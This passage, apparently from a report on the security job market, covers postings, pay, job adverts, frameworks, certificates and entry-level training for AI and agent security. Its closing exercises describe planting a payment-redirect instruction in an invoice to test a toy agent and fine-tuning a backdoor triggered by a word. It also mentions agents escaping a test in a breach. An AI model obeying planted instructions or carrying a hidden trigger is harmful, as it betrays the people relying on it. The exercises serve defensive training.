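The most detailed figures come from Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies co-founded by Cisco. Two members, the job site Indeed and the workforce software company Cornerstone, supplied data on job postings in the G7 countries from April 2024 to March 2026. The researchers searched cybersecurity postings for keywords about AI skills and compared each half-year with the same months a year earlier.

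Between October 2024 and March 2025, an average of 14.2% of cybersecurity postings asked for AI skills, compared with 28.5% a year later. The total number of postings grew by 9.5% over the same year, so the number asking for AI skills rose by about 120%, while the number not asking for them fell by about 9%. Some employers probably created new jobs, while others added a line about AI to an advert they would have published anyway, and a keyword count doesn't separate the two.

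The Consortium also looked at postings that it tagged as agent-related and counted the skills they mention:

| Skill | Share of agent-related postings |
|---|---|
| Automation in Python | 55% |
| Prompt and context engineering (choosing what text a model receives) | 46% |
| Security of AI models | 42% |
| Agent orchestration (coordinating several agents) | 38% |
| Running models in production | 34% |
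| Databases and pipelines that let a model search documents | 29% |
| AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 27% |
| Model governance and evaluation | 24% |

More than half of these postings don't mention model security, and most of the eight skills listed apply to building agents as well as securing them. Identity isn't on the list. Employers may be advertising identity work under existing titles, since identity and access management engineers account for 7% of all cybersecurity postings.

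In the US, the median advertised salary in postings that ask for AI skills was 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity postings, according to data from Lightcast, a labour market analytics company. Cisco's report calls this premium real but doesn't mention adjusting for seniority, employer or location. If senior jobs ask for AI skills more often, the gap would appear even if no employer paid extra for those skills. The 14.9% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much an engineer's pay would rise after a course in prompt engineering.

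Postings with a senior title grew by 65.0% in the year to the latest half-year, and those with a junior title by 5.9%. Senior titles make up 6.7% of postings and junior titles 0.7%, so the comparison leaves out the other 92.6%. The Consortium used titles because many postings don't state the years of experience required, and it acknowledges that a title is partly a marketing choice.

Postings for digital forensics analysts grew by 453%. A rise from 36 postings to 199 would produce the same percentage. The Consortium presents the growth as an early signal because the numbers are small, but its counts of forensics postings with AI skills are inconsistent. It gives 197 for a whole year, but also 150 to 200 for each half-year. Postings with AI skills make up 4.2% of all forensics postings, compared with 28.5% for cybersecurity as a whole. The 453% is for an ordinary forensics job title, so it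 doesn't measure demand for people who investigate AI agents.

### Limits of the job data

"AI skills" covers at least three things: using AI to defend a network, building AI systems, and securing them. An analyst who supervises an agent that sorts security alerts counts the same as an engineer who limits what a payments agent can do. The doubling therefore can't show how many companies are hiring for agent security.

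The number of job adverts doesn't show how many people were hired either. Anthropic first published one of the adverts discussed below in February 2026, updated it in August and accepts applications on a rolling basis, so it could have hired several people from that advert or none.

The Consortium's members also have a reason to describe a keyword trend as a skills gap, though this doesn't make the counts wrong. They sell security products, recruitment services and training, and Cisco says their joint goal is to train 130 million people over the next decade.

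More independent data shows weaker demand. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) counted 32,370 postings for core cyber security jobs, 33% fewer than the year before. The count appears to cover 2024, based on the monthly average that TechRound reports, so the fall probably came before the growth that the Consortium measured. Even 9.5% growth after the fall would leave UK postings about 27% below their earlier level. The UK report also found that only 42% of employers had given their staff any AI training.

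Counts of new job titles call for particular caution. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu, 2025), a University of Oulu study, found only 72 postings for prompt engineers among 20,662 LinkedIn postings for data and AI jobs in April 2025. A year later, prompt and context engineering appears in 46% of the Consortium's agent-related security postings. The two samples cover different jobs, but they suggest that prompt engineering became part of other jobs more than a job of its own. The same could happen with agent security, in which case counting the title would miss most of the people who do the work.

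### Skills for each kind of work

Each of the three kinds of work builds on an existing profession. The last column lists suggested tasks that a candidate without years in a job with the right title could do to show competence.

| Kind of work | Existing profession | New knowledge | Task that would show competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | Infrastructure and software supply chain security | How training data, weights and serving systems depend on one another; how backdoors get into a model | Verify a signed model release, trace its data sets, and explain which faults these checks would miss |
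| Agent security | Application security and cloud isolation | Prompt injection, limits on tool calls, testing systems whose output varies | Get a test payments agent to draft a payment to the wrong account, then prevent it without relying on the model |
| Agent identity | Identity and access management | Delegation through several agents, workload identity, linking an action to a person's approval | Design tokens that let a sub-agent read orders but not create drafts, and show that a withdrawn right stops working |

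An engineer from any of these professions still has something to learn from the other two, as the earlier examples of the malicious invoice and the shared key show.

### Three job adverts

Three job adverts from large employers each match one kind of work fairly closely. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* is mainly about AI system security, including protecting model weights and training data. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* covers sandboxing, policy enforcement and monitoring for agents. Okta's *AI Identity Architect* would decide how agents inside Okta prove their identity and act for employees. Anthropic's advert dates from 2026, and the other two are undated.

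| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Okta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | At least 8 years in software engineering, with deep security expertise | No minimum, but a record of running secure services | At least 7 years in identity or security architecture |
| Main technical requirements | Identity systems, cryptography, management of keys and passwords | Isolation, network security, cloud security | OAuth token exchange, MCP, SPIFFE and SPIRE |
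| Knowledge of AI | No machine learning requirement | Experience with AI security is "nice-to-have" | Record of securing agents in production |
| Advertised pay per year | $405,000–485,000 | $266,000–445,000 | $242,000–332,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area |

Two leading AI developers are thus looking mainly for experienced security engineers and don't require them to know AI already. Okta is stricter and asks for a record of securing agents in live systems, which few people can have had time to build. The adverts give some support, at least on recruitment, to the agencies that want AI security to stay within established cyber security.

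Identity appears in all three adverts. Anthropic asks for a deep understanding of identity systems and counts SPIFFE experience as a bonus, and OpenAI asks for knowledge of workload identity in the cloud. So identity is probably the safest choice for an engineer who can't decide where to specialise.

In other adverts, agent work is part of a broader role. Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Access Management* would oversee access for employees, cloud systems and outside software, and help decide how agents receive permissions and how people review them. Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* would run six-month experiments, for example on whether researchers can still work in an extremely isolated environment, or whether cryptographic proofs can confirm which model is running. Okta's *Senior Forward Deployed Engineer* would build tests for unusual delegation chains and check that emergency shutdowns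 work. Experience with these older systems is still the main route into the field.

Pay depends heavily on the employer. Insight Global's *Agentic Identity Engineer* (2026), a contract job in Miramar, Florida, offers $68 to $85 an hour to design access controls for agents. At 2,080 hours a year, that is roughly $141,000 to $177,000, well below Okta's range for similar work. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for a small number of very experienced engineers, so their salaries are little help in estimating what the payments company would have to pay.

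### The NICE framework

The NICE framework, which NIST maintains, is a US catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills that cybersecurity work requires. Employers and colleges use it to describe jobs and courses in common terms. It groups related knowledge and skills into competency areas, one of which is AI security.

NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0*, released on 3 December 2025, lists 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements for this area, the first such list to be published. NIST newly drafted 31 of the knowledge statements and seven of the skill statements. The other 52 of the 90 were already in the framework, so NIST evidently expects much of what security staff know to carry over to AI.

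NIST also rewrote the description of the area. The earlier version, which CISA still reproduces, covers the ability to secure AI against attacks, contain it where people use it and reduce threats from malicious AI. The new version describes understanding AI systems and using them securely, so that their benefits outweigh their risks. That suits an employee who works with AI, but the old wording was closer to the job of securing the payments agent. The area has more than three times as many knowledge statements as skill statements, so it works better as an outline for an introductory course than as a description of a specialist's work.

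NIST partly intended this. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* describes the competency area as broad and basic, and sets out plans to add AI tasks to the framework's work roles, which correspond more closely to jobs. The new role in NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released in April, covers supply chain risk, not AI. CyberSeek (2025), a US tracker of cybersecurity jobs, sorts adverts by NICE categories, so because of this gap it would probably spread agent security jobs across several older categories.

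Agent identity could fit under access controls, a different competency area from AI security. CISA's *NICE Framework Competency Areas* describes access controls as managing roles and secure access to protected data. A training course based only on the AI security area could therefore leave out much of what an agent identity specialist needs.

### New certificates

Two new certificates cover this field more directly. CompTIA, an industry body that sells certification exams, launched SecAI+ in February 2026. The exam covers basic AI concepts, securing AI systems, using AI in security work, and governance. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, launched Advanced in AI Security Management in August 2025. Candidates must already hold either CISM or CISSP, two established security certificates. The exam covers AI governance, risk management, and technical controls.

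SecAI+ suits an engineer better, and ISACA's certificate suits a manager who has to write policy. Neither concentrates on agent identity. Both are too new for there to be good evidence on whether their holders do the work better. Testing this would require giving certified and uncertified engineers of similar experience the same task, such as finding a test agent's excess permissions, and comparing the results. Higher salaries among certificate holders wouldn't settle the question, because ambitious and experienced people may be more likely to take the exam.

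Job adverts give certificates little weight. Okta lists three older ones as "welcome but not required or expected", and Anthropic's and OpenAI's adverts for the two engineering jobs in the table list none. But these are senior jobs, and a certificate may help more with a first application, when a candidate has little else to show. SANS's *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report* (2026) promotes certificates as one way for teams to build skills, but SANS is affiliated with GIAC, which sells them.

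### The entry-level problem

Many security careers begin in a security operations centre, where junior analysts sort through alerts from the company's systems, most of them harmless. Suppose an alert shows that the payments agent searched hundreds of old messages at 3 a.m. A junior analyst would look up who started the run, find that the agent was working through a month-end backlog, and close the alert. After a few hundred such alerts, the analyst starts to recognise the rare search that doesn't fit the usual pattern.

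Companies now use agents to sort such alerts, so the analyst sees mainly the difficult ones and has to judge whether the agent handled the rest correctly. That takes experience that analysts used to get from the routine alerts. According to Cisco's report, the work AI automates first is the work where people learned judgment.

Cisco also surveyed 8,000 security leaders in 30 markets in May 2026. When asked which skills are hardest to find in entry-level candidates, 49% chose hands-on experience with AI agents, 48% technical depth and 45% human skills such as communication. But when they chose up to three investment priorities for the next two years, only 25% included people, while 36% included AI-powered defence.

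It's less clear how much AI has reduced entry-level hiring. Junior postings grew slowly in the latest half-year, after falling slightly in the previous one. Budget cuts or a surplus of experienced applicants could also lead employers to prefer senior staff. The loss of practice is a serious concern even if hiring doesn't fall, because a company can employ many juniors who never sort an alert themselves.

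The Consortium wants companies to have junior staff take turns doing basic tasks by hand and to make them the main reviewers of AI-generated work. It compares this to airline pilots, who regularly rehearse engine failures in simulators. A beginner who reviews an agent's work before doing the basic tasks by hand may have no basis for disagreeing with it. Ian Molloy, a security researcher at IBM who took part in the Consortium's panel, warns that people without expertise may keep approving an agent's recommendations. It would be safer for a junior to sort a sample of alerts before seeing the agent's answers, then compare the two and discuss the differences with a senior colleague.

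This costs money, since the company pays a person to repeat work that an agent has already done, and the junior may then leave for a competitor. But the repeated work also has an immediate use, which is to measure how often the agent gets alerts wrong. If the junior and the agent disagree on 20 of 500 alerts, a senior analyst can review only those 20 to find mistakes by either of them, but will miss any alert that both got wrong.

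Apprenticeships are another remedy. In Washington, the University of the District of Columbia runs a paid 12-month programme with Accenture and two other partners. Apprentices complete 15 weeks of technical training and spend nine months on Accenture's teams. Colleges can also simulate the missing work with exercises in which students sort alerts or supervise an agent that makes mistakes. The Consortium describes its members' programmes only as examples, and hasn't evaluated whether graduates make better judgements.

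The evidence that practising with AI damages skills is also mixed. The Consortium cites a 2025 experiment by Lira and colleagues in which people who practised with AI put in less effort but did better on later tests without it. The experiment was on writing, where learners can study a good example on the page. The result may not apply to security, because analysts learn much less from an alert an agent has closed unless they can examine the agent's evidence.

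### Practice exercises for a newcomer

A newcomer can build much of this experience with a toy version of the payments agent. The Consortium recommends a sandbox with disposable files, network access only to approved addresses, and temporary, narrowly limited credentials that exist only for the exercise. A small open-weight model can run locally without a network connection, while a rented model needs a connection to its provider and a key, which should have a low spending limit. The Hugging Face breach began when agents escaped from a test, so the sandbox should never contain a work password or a connection to a real mailbox, bank or employer.

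The exercises below start with a single agent and gradually add the other parts of the work.

1. **Permissions.** Use a folder of invented invoices as the mailbox, a small table as the order database and a text file as the payment system. Before the first run, write down which rights the agent needs and when it must stop and ask. After 20 invoices, compare that list with the rights it used, and explain every difference.
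2. **Prompt injection.** Add an instruction to one invoice to pay a different account, and run the agent on it 50 times. Then add an ordinary program that compares account numbers with the supplier table, and repeat the test. If the agent never obeyed the instruction in the first test, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, because an attack that works 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row.
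3. **Delegation.** Install an open-source authorization server on the same machine and issue a token that names both a manager and the agent. Present it to the wrong service, after it has expired, and for an action outside its scope. All three requests should fail. Then add a sub-agent and try to obtain a token for it with more rights than its parent has.
4. **Model files.** Sign the files of a small open-weight model, change one number in a copy and confirm that the check fails. Then fine-tune another copy so that it behaves differently after a certain word, and sign that one too. The signature will be valid, which makes the limits of signing hard to forget.
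5. **Shutdown.** Copy one of the agent's tokens, end the agent's process and revoke its access. Keep sending requests with the copied token and time how long the payment system accepts them. Repeat the test with a shorter token lifetime, and then with a payment system that checks every token with the authorization server.
6. **Investigation.** Ask a friend to cause one bad payment, by planting an instruction, using a copied token or changing the agent's memory. Work out from the logs what happened before asking the agent for its explanation. If the logs can't distinguish between the three causes, add the missing fields and have the friend try again.

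A written record of these exercises, including the tests that failed and the changes that fixed them, would give an employer something concrete to ask about. A newcomer still needs supervised work on a live system, because practising on a toy agent doesn't involve old systems, impatient colleagues or payment deadlines. A sensible first assignment would be to review the permissions of one low-risk agent, with a senior engineer approving any change.
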